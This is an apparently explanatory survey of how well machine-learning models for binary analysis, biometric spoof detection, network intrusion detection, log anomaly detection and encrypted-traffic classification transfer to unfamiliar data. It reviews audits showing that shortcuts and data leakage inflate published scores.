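A compiler translates source code into machine code, the bytes that a processor runs, and usually discards the names and boundaries of functions. Analysts who study malware or closed-source software have to recover them. Before deep learning, tools looked for known patterns, such as the instructions that typically open a function, but a compiler may remove those instructions when it optimizes a program for speed.

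Pei, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *XDA*, pre-trained a transformer on machine code before teaching it to find function boundaries:

1. The training program takes a sequence of bytes and picks 20% of them at random. It replaces half of these with a special marker and half with random bytes.
2. The network predicts the original bytes from their surroundings. The training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct ones, which requires no labels.
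3. The researchers add a small classifier that labels each byte as the start of a function, the end of one, or neither. They then fine-tune the whole network on programs with known boundaries.

Learning to predict hidden bytes can help the network with the second task, finding where functions start and end. A function often reserves memory near its start and releases the same amount near its end. If the number of reserved bytes is hidden, the network can predict it from the instruction that releases them. Learning that the two instructions belong together also helps the network find the function's boundaries.

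The researchers used three collections of programs containing 3,121 files. They pre-trained XDA on two collections, fine-tuned it on 10% of the third and tested it on the rest. Its average F1 for function boundaries was 99.0%, compared with 81.8% for IDA Pro, a commercial tool, and 78.1% for a recurrent network from earlier research. Because the fine-tuning files came from the same compilers as the test files, this result mainly shows that pre-trained weights help when some local labels are available.

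Other experiments tested the fine-tuned weights in unfamiliar settings:

| Test | XDA's F1 |
|---|---|
| Ten software projects absent from training, with a different version of the compiler | 98.1% to 99.2% |
| Fine-tuned at one optimization level, tested at another | 98.5% to 99.8% |
| The ten projects after a program had deliberately obscured their code | 98.0% to 99.2% |

The recurrent network's F1 ranged from 2.8% to 81% when its training and test programs had different optimization levels, probably because it relied on patterns that optimization removes. The tool that obscured the code was based on clang, a compiler absent from XDA's training data, so the last test comes closest to testing XDA on an unfamiliar compiler. But the researchers had turned optimization off for that test, which tends to make function boundaries easier to see.

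Code that appears in both the training and test data can raise a memorizing model's score here too. The recurrent network scored 96.5% when 80% of the test sequences also appeared in the training data, but 70.1% when only 20% did. XDA's score fell only from 99.9% to 99.1% over the same change.

XDA and the recurrent network have different architectures, so the gap between their scores doesn't show how much pre-training contributed. To measure that, Pei and colleagues trained XDA's architecture from random weights on one group of Windows programs. It reached an F1 of about 90%, compared with over 98% after pre-training. The recurrent network had scored 78.4% on these programs, so more than half of XDA's improvement over it seems to have come from the architecture and its training procedure.

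Pre-training also reduced the number of labelled programs needed, an effect that the experiments with malware pictures did not measure. In a test with large Windows programs, XDA needed two labelled programs to exceed an F1 of 90%. The recurrent network never reached 90%, even with all 78 available training programs. This is a practical advantage for XDA because analysts can easily gather unlabelled programs for pre-training.

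The final scores make the pre-trained weights look more general than they were. After pre-training on 32-bit Windows programs, the network's uncertainty about a hidden byte in a 64-bit Linux program was equivalent to choosing between 2.5 equally likely values. The figure was 1.25 when it was pre-trained on 64-bit Linux programs instead. Random guessing would give 256, so much of the knowledge carried over, but some was specific to the platform. All the programs were for the x86 family of processors, so the tests don't measure how well XDA works on programs for the ARM processors in most phones.

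A model that finds function boundaries transfers to unfamiliar programs more easily than one that finds vulnerabilities. Every compiler for a given system has to produce functions that can be called and can return control, and the bytes themselves contain most of the evidence for where each function begins and ends. The labels are also reliable, because the researchers took them from the compiler's debugging information. Whether a function is vulnerable, by contrast, may depend on a caller missing from the input, and experts can disagree about the label.

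### Matching functions across processors

Suppose an analyst knows of a flaw in a library and wants to find every device whose software contains that flaw. The devices may have different processors, for which the same source code compiles to entirely different bytes. But a function's control flow, the order in which its steps can run, often stays similar; for example, a loop in the source code usually remains a loop on every processor.

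*Neural Network-based Graph Embedding for Cross-Platform Binary Code Similarity Detection* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that turns a function's control-flow graph into a list of numbers. Two copies of such a network with identical weights can be trained as a pair, with each copy receiving one function. Training moves the two lists closer together if the functions came from the same source code and farther apart if they didn't. An analyst can then compare functions by measuring the distance between their lists. Xu and colleagues' system was much more accurate than earlier ones and produced the lists 1,000 to 10,000 times faster.

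Domain-adversarial training can match the wrong examples with each other. Training in pairs avoids this because each function has a known counterpart in the other domain. The pairs are easy to make, since a program can compile the same source code for several processors, and nobody has to label them by hand. But the network learns to ignore only the differences that appear in its training pairs, and a new compiler might produce others.

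*A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* (2025) tests changes of optimization level, compiler and processor separately and in combination. *EXHIB* (2026) adds a distinction that compiler tests miss, between one source function compiled in two ways and two separately written functions that do the same thing. A network could match two compiled versions of one function by recognizing traces of the shared source code, without being able to recognize what the function does.

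Independent comparisons suggest that scores depend heavily on the dataset. Marcelli and colleagues made one such comparison in 2022, and *Is Function Similarity Over-Engineered?* (2024) reused one of their datasets along with four others. On a set of malware, a basic transformer scored about 0.53 and BSim, an existing search tool, scored about 0.15, where higher is better. On the data from Marcelli and colleagues, the transformer scored only about 0.09 and BSim about 0.31. A team choosing between the two could have picked the wrong one if it had tested only one dataset. Another method, REFuSe, scored about 0.68 on both.

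Which method performs best can also depend on the measure. *Understanding the AI-powered Binary Code Similarity Detection* (2024) found that methods that were better at separating matching from non-matching pairs were not always better at finding a function in a large collection. A method that wrongly matches 1% of unrelated functions does well on a balanced set of pairs, but in a search through 100,000 functions it would return about 1,000 wrong ones, and the right one could be far down the list.

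### Sensors and chips

With biometric data, domains can differ by the sensor that recorded the input rather than by project or compiler. An attacker can present an iris upside down so that a recognition system treats it as a new person's. In Czajka's study of this attack, reported by Thaler and colleagues, learned features beat hand-made ones only if the sensor stayed the same.

A likely explanation is that the network used every pattern that helped, including brightness and noise specific to one camera. Eyelid shape, by contrast, shows which way up an eye is in images from any camera.

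Hand-designed features can also be too specific. *Deep Representations for Iris, Face, and Fingerprint Spoofing Detection* (2014) describes earlier work in which Czajka looked for regular patterns that a printer leaves in a paper copy of an iris. These patterns come from the attack rather than the camera, so any sufficiently sharp camera should record them. They would not help detect a fake made without a printer, such as a patterned contact lens.

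Changing the fingerprint reader reduced the performance of Chugh and colleagues' networks far more on one year's competition data than on another's. Successful transfer between one pair of readers is therefore little evidence that a network will transfer well between another pair.

Models trained on a chip's power use or electromagnetic signals have a similar problem. Manufacturing makes two units of the same chip slightly different, and the measuring equipment and its position add further differences. A random split of measurements from one unit keeps all of these constant, so only a test on a second unit can show whether the weights transfer. Training on several units could help for the same reason that training on several compilers does.

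Varying the sensor is much harder than varying the compiler. A team can compile the same source code with dozens of settings in an afternoon and know exactly which functions correspond. To get equivalent data for irises or fingerprints, it would have to test the same people and the same fakes on every sensor.

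## Tests on unfamiliar networks and computer systems

A company seldom has labelled attacks from its own network, so it would like to use an intrusion detection model trained on someone else's. Researchers simulate this by training a detector on one public dataset and testing it on another. Most of these datasets come from testbeds, networks where researchers generate ordinary traffic and then run attacks.

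### What a flow record contains

Many detectors receive a summary of each connection instead of its packets. *DEEPWEAVE* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Software groups packets that have the same two addresses, protocol and two ports (numbers that identify programs or services on each machine), and summarizes each group in one row of a table. To do this, it updates running statistics as packets arrive, such as the bytes sent in each direction, the gaps between packets, and the TCP flags, which mark steps like opening and closing a connection.

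Two tables can record the same quantity differently. Saad and colleagues use two formats, one with durations in microseconds and the other in milliseconds, so a two-second connection is 2,000,000 in the first and 2,000 in the second. That difference is easy to fix once someone notices it, but it is harder to correct for programs that separate one connection from the next differently, because this changes every total in the row.

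Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, combined three datasets from industrial and household devices. One dataset had no TCP flag data, so they filled its flag columns with zeros. In the other two, a zero means that a packet did not carry the flag, so a zero in the combined data is ambiguous.

Labeling rules vary as well. In *Evaluating Tabular Representation Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Butt, Hotho and Schlör (2026) counted the victim's replies in one dataset as attack traffic, along with the attacker's traffic. That is a reasonable choice, but a model trained under a different rule would score lower because the rules differ.

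### Near-perfect at home, poor elsewhere

In an influential 2024 test, Cantone, Marrocco and Bria trained four classifiers on one dataset from an office-type network and tested them on three other datasets, according to Hakim and colleagues. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the training network but no better than chance on the others. Cantone and colleagues blamed the drop on anomalies peculiar to each dataset.

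Newer studies mostly agree. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) used CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018, two datasets with the same columns and largely the same attack tools but different network layouts, which should make weight reuse easy. The table shows how three models did when they only had to separate attacks from harmless traffic. All three combine many decision trees, and none is a neural network.

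| Model | 2017 to 2018: attacks caught | 2017 to 2018: alarms that were correct | 2018 to 2017: attacks caught | 2018 to 2017: alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 68.3% | 89.7% | 40.1% | 53.8% |
| AdaBoost | 36.7% | 87.7% | 63.3% | 32.5% |
| XGBoost | 23.5% | 99.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% |

The random forest's result on the 2018 data is the best in the table, but it overstates how reliable the model's alarms would be on the full dataset. Its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless flows. Campos had cut the harmless flows from about 13.5 million to 2 million, leaving fewer of them than attacks. If all 13.5 million had been included and the error rates had stayed the same, only about 56% of the alarms would have been correct.

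*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on UNSW-NB15, a general network dataset, and TON_IoT, which covers connected devices. A random forest trained and tested on the same dataset had an accuracy of 95.1% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON_IoT. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other, its accuracy was 38.1% in one direction and 39.5% in the other.

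Those figures are worse than chance. The published scores imply that the forest trained on UNSW-NB15 flagged 38% of the attacks in TON_IoT and about 62% of the harmless records, so a flagged record was less likely to be an attack than an unflagged one. Part of the drop may come from the inputs, because the cross-dataset models used only the seven columns that both datasets share, while the others used all of them. Hossain and colleagues did not report how well models using only those seven columns perform when trained and tested on the same dataset.

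When moved to TON_IoT, logistic regression, a weighted sum of the inputs, flagged 99.8% of the attacks but also nearly all the harmless traffic. Its accuracy was still 77.8% because about 78% of the test records were attacks. A program that flagged every record would have done just as well.

Hakim and colleagues compared a decision tree with three small neural networks. They trained all four on the Edge-IIoTset dataset, where each reached an F1 of about 0.97, and tested them on two other computer networks with realistic shares of attacks.

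| Model | Edge-IIoTset (home) | Gotham | WUSTL-IIoT-2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 0.134 |
| Fully connected network | 0.972 | 0.253 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional network | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.102 |
| Recurrent network | 0.971 | 0.275 | 0.093 |
| *Flagging every record (calculated)* | | *0.192* | *0.136* |

On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, all four models did worse than a baseline that flags everything. On Gotham, the fully connected and recurrent networks did somewhat better than this baseline, but the other two models did not.

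The likely cause is the models' use of port information as a shortcut. Researchers already knew that the destination port alone can predict the labels in some intrusion datasets, so Hakim and colleagues replaced port numbers with four broad categories, including one for records with no port, but the models then relied on the categories. The decision tree's most influential feature was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of the attack records in Edge-IIoTset but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021.

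However, the models had little else to learn from. Their only inputs were a port category at each end, one of four protocol categories and four flags, which allow at most 4 × 4 × 4 × 16 = 1,024 different records. Any model of such data is equivalent to a lookup table with 1,024 entries, which helps explain why such different architectures scored almost the same on the network they were trained on. The experiment shows convincingly that models using these inputs do not transfer to other computer networks, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks with richer inputs.

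Removing ports altogether doesn't solve the problem either. Hakim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bilal and colleagues that excluded both ports and addresses and still found F1 losses of up to 30 percentage points between industrial datasets.

Decision trees and random forests fail as badly as deep learning models, so a different architecture is unlikely to help. The models fit the patterns in their training data well, but many of those patterns are specific to one network.

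### Are the datasets to blame?

A detector could fail on a second dataset because the network differs, the attacks differ, or one of the datasets contains mistakes. Campos provides some evidence that helps separate these causes.

An attacker who guesses passwords for an hour produces thousands of nearly identical flows. A random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set, so the model is tested on flows much like those it trained on. Campos therefore trained on all but one attack campaign and tested on the one left out. Where the data did not identify campaigns, he separated them by the day of the attack. On CIC-IDS2017, F1 fell from 0.997 with a random split to 0.596 for the best model, even though the network was the same.

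A random forest trained on the 2017 network had an F1 of 0.776 on the 2018 data. The best random forest trained on the 2018 network, with the tested campaign left out, had 0.767. The forest therefore did no worse on another network than on a new campaign in the same network. The comparison slightly favors the forest trained on 2017 data, because leaving out a campaign sometimes removed the only 2018 examples of a particular attack tool, while the 2017 data contained similar tools. In the other direction, changing networks lowered the score more than a new campaign alone did. XGBoost scored 0.596 on new campaigns in the 2017 data when it was trained on the same network and 0.274 when it was trained on the 2018 network.

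Mistakes in the data also affect the results. The software that produced CIC-IDS2017 divided some connections incorrectly and mislabeled some flows. Liu and colleagues later reprocessed the original traffic, and the best F1 for unseen campaigns rose from 0.596 to 0.949 on their corrected version. This suggests that a detector can recognize a new campaign if its training data are sound. However, some of the gain may have come from Campos keeping only successful attacks from the corrected dataset, since failed attempts are presumably harder to tell from ordinary traffic.

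Nobody yet knows how far the same corrections would close the gap between networks. Campos left out the corrected 2018 dataset of about 63 million flows because it was too large for his computers. Running the transfer test on both corrected datasets would be one of the more useful experiments in this field.

Some dataset flaws make a detector look better than it is. Campos was surprised that models recognized many cross-site scripting attacks in CIC-IDS2018. These attacks hide malicious code in the text that a browser exchanges with a website, which flow records don't contain. He suspects that the models learned the timing or packet sizes of the tool that generated the attacks. If so, they would miss the same attack from a different tool.

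### What does carry over

Attacks keep some of their properties on any network, which is a good reason to expect detectors to transfer. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti build on this idea in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022). One of their examples is a machine infected with botnet software, which contacts its controller at regular intervals regardless of other activity on the network. They propose combining samples from several networks so that a detector can learn attacks that have never appeared on its own.

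Harmless traffic still differs between networks, and mixing datasets can create a new shortcut. If the attacks come from one network and the harmless traffic from another, a model can succeed by recognizing the network. The Android detector in Arp and colleagues' case study similarly learned, partly, to recognize the app store.

The most encouraging results come from Butt and colleagues, who transferred only part of the model. They trained an encoder on one of three datasets, froze it, and used it to turn records from another dataset into representations. They then trained a new classifier or anomaly detector on those representations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless record, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

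| Encoder | Mean AUC with a classifier trained on target labels | Mean AUC with an anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, a general model for tables | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| SCARF, which learns by matching altered copies of a record | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Class-conditioned version of that approach | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The best combinations exceeded 0.95, but scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.97, so a team could be lucky or unlucky in its choice of source. Supervised transfers to UNSW-NB15 often scored 0.85 or below, while those to the CIDDS dataset scored highest.

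These results are consistent with the failures described earlier, because the part of the model that makes the decision had learned from the target network. The classifiers needed labels from that network, and although the anomaly detectors didn't, Butt and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose their settings. They acknowledge that a team without labels would need another way to choose. By contrast, Campos cites a study by Verkerken and colleagues in which four anomaly detectors performed worse when moved between the 2017 and 2018 datasets.

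A detector with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. The best anomaly detector on UNSW-NB15 had an AUC of 0.97, but its precision, averaged over all levels of detection, was only about 0.50. Attacks make up roughly 4% of that dataset, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the harmless records produces as many alarms as the attacks do. Random weights did surprisingly well in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but Butt and colleagues did not include an encoder with random weights, so it is hard to know how much their encoders had learned about traffic.

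In the same study, the researchers trained and tested several methods on each dataset separately, including BERT, a transformer designed for language processing. BERT tied for the best average rank with a plain autoencoder followed by a standard classifier. This supports borrowing methods from other fields, though the gain here was small. Results also varied widely between datasets. An autoencoder followed by a random forest had an F1 of 0.882 on CIDDS, 0.801 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.388 on CIC-IDS2018. All three datasets consist of flow records and the task was the same, so data type was not enough to predict success.

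Single flows may also contain too little information to transfer. *Flow-based Network Intrusion Detection Based on BERT Masked Language Model* (2023) describes a detector that interprets each flow in the context of its neighbours in a sequence. Early tests gave good and consistent results across domains, though the researchers wanted more testing on recent data. In *Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System* (2025), Jameel, Ghosh and El Gamal average each record with those before it and report that this helps a model trained on one kind of attack recognize others.

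Adding context is sensible, but it may help less on a live network than on a testbed. Researchers often run a testbed attack without a break, so the flows next to a malicious one are usually malicious too. On a live network, a careful intruder's few connections would be scattered among thousands of ordinary ones.

### How many local labels repair the loss

If a detector fails on a new network, a team can label some of that network's traffic and train the detector further. The amount of work depends on how many labels the detector needs.

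Hakim and colleagues tried this on Gotham with between about 600 and 14,805 labelled records. The outcomes were remarkably uneven:

- The decision tree showed no improvement until it had all 14,805 records, when its F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638.
- The recurrent network reached 0.585 with 2,961 records but fell back to 0.429 with 14,805.
- The fully connected network improved only from 0.264 to 0.289.
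- The convolutional network did not improve at all.

The training procedures explain some of this. Hakim and colleagues retrained the tree on its original data, about 210,000 records, plus 2,961 new ones. The new records were less than 2% of the total, so the original ones could easily outweigh them. The researchers fine-tuned the neural networks on the new records alone, for only five passes and at a tenth of the original learning rate, which may have changed the networks too little. Because they did not train any model on the Gotham records alone, the tree's recovery shows that local labels help, but not that the Edge-IIoTset data contributed anything.

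In *Overcoming the Lack of Labeled Data* (2019), Singla, Bertino and Verma found that when new training data were scarce, a neural network first trained on related traffic was much better at identifying new attacks than one trained from scratch. Li and colleagues point out that this approach can't be applied directly if the two training datasets have different columns.

In *Preparing Network Intrusion Detection Deep Learning Models with Minimal Data*, Singla, Bertino and Verma (2020) used domain-adversarial training, which pushes a neural network towards features that do not reveal which dataset a record came from. They also trained on a small number of labelled records from the target dataset, and report highly accurate models whether or not the two datasets had the same columns. A project summary, *Adversarial Domain Adaptation Learning for Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Based Military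 Solutions*, reports that the method beat fine-tuning and training without transfer in two test cases, but that other applications may need more experiments.

The target labels probably matter more than one would expect from so few, because even a handful of labelled attacks would expose a reversed match like the one in Zhao and colleagues' example. Training without target labels can't detect such a match.

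Saad and colleagues tested their system, DeepWeave, with very few labels. It combines a neural network with explicit rules that software derives from the training data. For example, one rule detects a kind of flooding attack from an unusually high rate of connection requests together with many connections that never complete. The rule keeps the same form on a new network, but its thresholds can be reset using a sample of harmless local traffic.

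DeepWeave was trained on CIC-IDS2018, with 500 examples of each attack class, and then tested on a network of connected devices. With no labelled examples from the new network, it did 14% better than an ordinary neural network. When both systems were fine-tuned on 10 and 50 examples per attack class, DeepWeave's lead grew to as much as 23% before it began to shrink. Neither system matched a model trained fully on data from the new network.

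DeepWeave's results support the idea that a relationship such as "far more unfinished connections than usual here" transfers better than a fixed number. However, the system still needed someone who understood the datasets, because Saad and colleagues removed by hand any rules that depended on the datasets' known quirks. The rules also came from a larger pool of labelled traffic than the examples used to train the neural network, so "50 labels" understates the information that went into the system.

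Choosing carefully which records to label could further reduce the amount of labeling needed. *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a method that picks the most informative records for an analyst to label and then generates artificial examples like them. This should help most with rare attacks, which a random sample of a few hundred records would probably miss. If one flow in 1,000 is malicious, an analyst would have to examine about 50,000 random flows to find 50 malicious ones.

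### Logs from one computer system to another

Programs also record what they are doing in logs. A log line usually comes from a template in the program's code, such as "Started service … on port …", and the program fills in the details when it runs. Software called a parser removes these details and replaces each line with the number of its template, known as a log key.

*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) treats a sequence of log keys as a language with an unusually strict grammar. Its recurrent network uses the most recent keys to estimate how likely each known key is to come next, and the detector raises an alarm when the actual next key is not among the few most likely.

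In one of Du and colleagues' examples, the keys 25, 18, 54 and 57 are followed once by 18 and once by 56. Both are normal, so a good model should list both as possible next keys. The network learns from ordinary logs and needs no labelled attacks.

DeepLog is a clear case of method reuse because it learns as language models do, by predicting the next item in a sequence. But its weights are useless on another system because the log keys are arbitrary numbers. Key 57 could stand for a finished download on one system and a failed login on another. Two sets of logs can both be sequences of whole numbers and have no symbols in common.

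A milder form of this problem occurs on a single system. If a software update changes the wording of a message, the parser gives it a new template, which the old model can't predict, so the model raises false alarms until it is retrained. *LogAnomaly* (2019) was designed to avoid these alarms. It compares templates by the meaning of their words, so it can treat a new message like a similar old one. It outperformed earlier detectors on two public datasets.

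Representing messages by their words also gives different systems a common vocabulary, which is needed to reuse a model's weights across them. "Started service A" and "Service A is now running" would have similar representations even if they came from unrelated programs. Word embeddings greatly reduced DeepLog's missed anomalies in an experiment by Choi and colleagues, which suggests that such representations are useful, but the experiment covered only one file system.

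Systems that describe events in the same terms can still differ in the order of those events, because the order depends on how a program works and how its owners use it. A model that predicts the next event would therefore flag normal activity on a new system, as other anomaly detectors do, even if it interpreted every message correctly.

Reusing weights is also less necessary for log models than for attack classifiers. A running system produces plenty of ordinary log data, so a team can usually train DeepLog from scratch on its own logs. Transferred weights would be most useful for a newly installed system with almost no history, or for one that an intruder may already have entered, since a model trained on that system's logs could learn to treat the intrusion as normal.

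## Audits of pre-trained models for encrypted traffic

Nearly all web traffic is now encrypted, so network operators can't identify it by reading its contents. Encrypted traffic classification is the task of identifying the application, website or malware behind a connection from what remains visible. Many researchers have borrowed architectures and pre-training procedures for this task from language processing and computer vision, and have reported accuracies of up to 98%. Audits published since 2025 have retested these models under changed conditions, often one change at a time, and are the clearest test so far of what a borrowed method contributes.

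### Packets as text and pictures

The language model BERT learns from ordinary text by filling in blanks, much as XDA learns from machine code by restoring hidden bytes. To fill the gap in "she poured milk into her ___", BERT has to learn something about what people pour milk into.

ET-BERT, short for Encrypted Traffic BERT, applies the same procedure to packets, with bytes in place of words. It also learns to judge whether two packets came from the same burst, meaning a run of consecutive packets in one connection. Its developers then add a classifier and fine-tune the whole network on labelled traffic. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, compare it with several successors:

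| Model | Borrowed architecture | Input | Pre-training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | BERT, for text | Bytes as words | Restore hidden bytes and match bursts |
| TrafficFormer | BERT | Bytes as words | Restore hidden bytes and guess packets' direction, order and connection |
| YaTC | Vision transformer, for images | Packets stacked as the rows of a picture | Restore hidden patches |
| NetMamba | Mamba, for long sequences | Packets stacked in the same way | Restore hidden parts |
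| netFound | BERT | Header fields, timing, direction and the first 12 bytes of content | Restore hidden parts |

### Why encrypted bytes leave nothing to restore

A network learns from filling in hidden parts of its input only if the visible parts contain information about them. A packet consists of headers, which machines use to deliver it, and a payload, the content. If a good cipher has encrypted the payload, each hidden byte in it is equally likely to be any of 256 values, whatever the other bytes are. No amount of training can make a network guess such a byte correctly more than once in 256 times on average.

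Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that TLS 1.3, the current standard for encrypting web traffic, is designed so that an encrypted message reveals only its length. The same text encrypts to different bytes each time. Some developers of traffic classifiers have suggested that ciphers are not perfectly random and leave patterns that a neural network can find. If that were true of modern ciphers, it would be a security flaw far more important than any traffic classifier.

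Some header fields are unpredictable too. *Where Do Flow Semantics Reside?* (Huang and Yang, 2026) notes that internet standards require a connection's first sequence number to be unpredictable to attackers. Training a network to restore such a field only adds noise to its weights.

These models scored so well partly because much of the "encrypted" test data was not encrypted. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that 98.9% of sessions in ISCXVPN2016 and 94.7% in USTC-TFC2016, two of the most popular datasets, were unencrypted. They looked for protocols such as TLS, so they may have missed other kinds of encryption, but this is unlikely to lower such high shares by much.

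Another reason is that a connection may include the website's name in plain text. The browser's opening TLS message usually contains this name, and researchers often use it to label the data. Wickramasinghe and colleagues estimate that the first 700 or so bytes of a session generally include it. Many classifiers take the first 784 bytes, arranged as a 28 × 28 image, so their input usually contains the name used as the label unless someone removes it.

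### How packets from one connection revealed the label

Zhao and colleagues retested five published models on three datasets, including ISCXVPN2016 and USTC-TFC2016, which are mostly unencrypted. In their hardest task, the model has to identify a website from a single packet. This task used CSTNET-TLS1.3, a collection of visits to 120 websites in which all the payloads are encrypted. The public version omits the opening messages that could reveal the site's name.

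Earlier researchers had usually shuffled all the packets and split them at random, so packets from one connection ended up in both the training and test sets. These packets share not only a website but also similar sequence numbers. TCP, the protocol that carries much of the web's data, numbers the bytes it sends, starting from a random number between 0 and about 4.3 billion. If a connection starts at 3,000,000,000 and sends 50,000 bytes, all its packets in that direction have sequence numbers between 3,000,000,000 and 3,000,050,000. The chance that a given other connection starts in that range is about 1 in 86,000. Acknowledgement numbers, which count the bytes received, and timestamps link the packets in the same way.

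A network can therefore learn from one connection that sequence numbers just above three billion mean website 57. This correctly labels the other packets of that connection, but it's useless for the next visit to website 57, which starts from a new random number.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on ET-BERT by changing the test:

| Test of ET-BERT on 120 websites | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets split at random, whole network fine-tuned | 97.4% |
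| Same, with sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps randomized in the test only | 19.5% |
| Same, with those fields removed from both training and test data | 52.2% |
| Packets split at random, no pre-training | 97.1% |
| Connections kept apart, whole network fine-tuned | 28.0% |
| Connections kept apart, encoder frozen | 10.9% |

The fall to 19.5% shows that the trained network depended heavily on those fields, but it overstates how much accuracy they contribute because the network had not adapted to their absence. After adapting, it reached 52.2% accuracy.

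*Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares changing IP addresses, which identify the machines at each end, only in the test data with changing them in the training data too. YaTC and NetMamba lost 11 to 13 points of F1 on USTC-TFC when the researchers set the addresses to zero only in the test data. Setting them to zero in training as well removed almost all of that loss. ET-BERT, which was given addresses in this study, recovered much less on the 120 websites. Its F1 fell from 82.4% to 4.3% with the test-only change and rose to 35.3% after matching changes in training.

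The gap between 52.2% and 28.0% suggests that other clues still linked packets from the same connection. Deleting suspicious fields one by one may not help much, because several fields can reveal the same information. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments on ISCXVPN, a classifier that used only the destination port lost 48 points when they kept connections apart, so the port had been a strong shortcut. Yet removing the port from a classifier that had all the fields lowered its score by only 0.1 points.

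They also varied the number of packets taken from each connection. With one packet per connection, a random split scored almost the same as a split that kept connections apart, as expected if shared connections are the problem. With all the packets, the random split scored 17.8 points higher on ISCXVPN. This is convincing evidence for Zhao and colleagues' explanation.

ET-BERT scored 97.1% without pre-training, which is the most damaging result for the model, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that its pre-training is mostly useless. That conclusion goes slightly further than the experiment allows. With a leak this large, a network can succeed by memorizing connections, which leaves pre-training almost no room to help. A better experiment would compare pre-trained and random starting weights with no connection shared between training and test data, but they removed pre-training only in the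 leaky test.

The leak may not account for the whole fall from 97.4% to 28.0%. For the stricter test, the researchers also balanced the training data by cutting every website's data down to the size of the smallest. When they classified whole connections instead of packets, ET-BERT did better with the unbalanced training data.

The 10.9% with a frozen encoder is still very low, although guessing evenly among the sites would get only 0.8%. ET-BERT's pre-training data probably included this dataset, which should have made the task easier. The model's representations barely grouped packets by website. For 71% of packets, none of the five packets with the most similar representations came from the same site. After fine-tuning on the random split, all five came from the same site for 97% of packets, so nearly all of the grouping came from the labelled data.

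### Pcap-Encoder and netFound

The other borrowed models had the same problem to different degrees. The table gives their accuracy, and that of Zhao and colleagues' own model, Pcap-Encoder, on single packets from the 120 websites.

| Model | Random split, fine-tuned | Connections apart, fine-tuned | Connections apart, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% | 10.9% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% | 15.5% |
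| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% | 8.8% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% | 29.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% | 1.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Pcap-Encoder also borrows from language processing. It starts from T5, a model trained on text to turn one piece of text into another, and continues as follows:

1. A program writes each packet as hexadecimal text. T5 learns to compress the packet into a single list of numbers and reconstruct it from that list. This stage uses about 500,000 packets.
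2. The network learns to answer questions about packets, such as what the destination address is or whether the checksum, a number for detecting transmission errors, is correct. The researchers wrote eight types of question and generated 50,000 examples. They asked nothing about the content of the payload.
3. They freeze the encoder and train a small classifier on top.

Plain T5, frozen and given the same packets, reached only 8.5%. Training on the questions alone raised this to 63.6%, and using both training stages raised it to 71.0%. T5's text-trained weights were therefore almost useless for this task until the researchers trained them on traffic. Its architecture and the question-answering method transferred to traffic, but someone who understood packet headers had to choose the questions.

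Pcap-Encoder's lead over the other models is less impressive than it looks, because it received IP addresses and most of the others did not. Without addresses, its F1, averaged equally over all websites, fell from 63.7% to 13.0%. Frozen TrafficFormer scored 24.0% with randomized addresses. In an early version of their study, Huang and Yang hid the addresses from every model, and frozen Pcap-Encoder identified only 7.1% of these samples correctly.

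A website's server address is a legitimate clue to its identity, and a firewall can use it. But a simple lookup table can do that, and this approach fails when a site moves or shares its servers with many others. The visitor's address, by contrast, may only reveal which machine the researchers used to record a site.

Simple models also made better use of the same information. Zhao and colleagues tested three decision-tree models using header fields that networking experts had selected. These models had F1 scores between 78.0% and 82.4%, compared with 63.7% for frozen Pcap-Encoder and 69.2% after fine-tuning. Without addresses, the tree models fell to about 40%, well above Pcap-Encoder's 13.0%. They were also much faster, with the slowest pre-trained models taking up to about 2,000 times as long as a random forest to classify the same data.

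The single-packet test was unfair to YaTC, NetMamba and netFound, which were designed for whole connections. To run these models, the researchers had to feed them the same packet several times. The models did far better on whole connections from the 120 websites, even when the training and test data shared no connections. After fine-tuning, YaTC reached 77.3%, NetMamba 78.3% and netFound 90.8%.

These are good results on fully encrypted data. A whole connection reveals the sizes, order and sometimes timing of its packets, which depend on what a website sends. netFound's pre-training covers some of this information, but netFound also received up to 72 packets per connection while the others received five, so the extra data could explain much of its lead. netFound did worse than frozen Pcap-Encoder at recognizing applications in ISCXVPN, scoring 56.6% against 69.2%. When netFound's own encoder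 was frozen, its accuracy on the 120 websites was only 28.0%.

### Simple baselines and stricter splits

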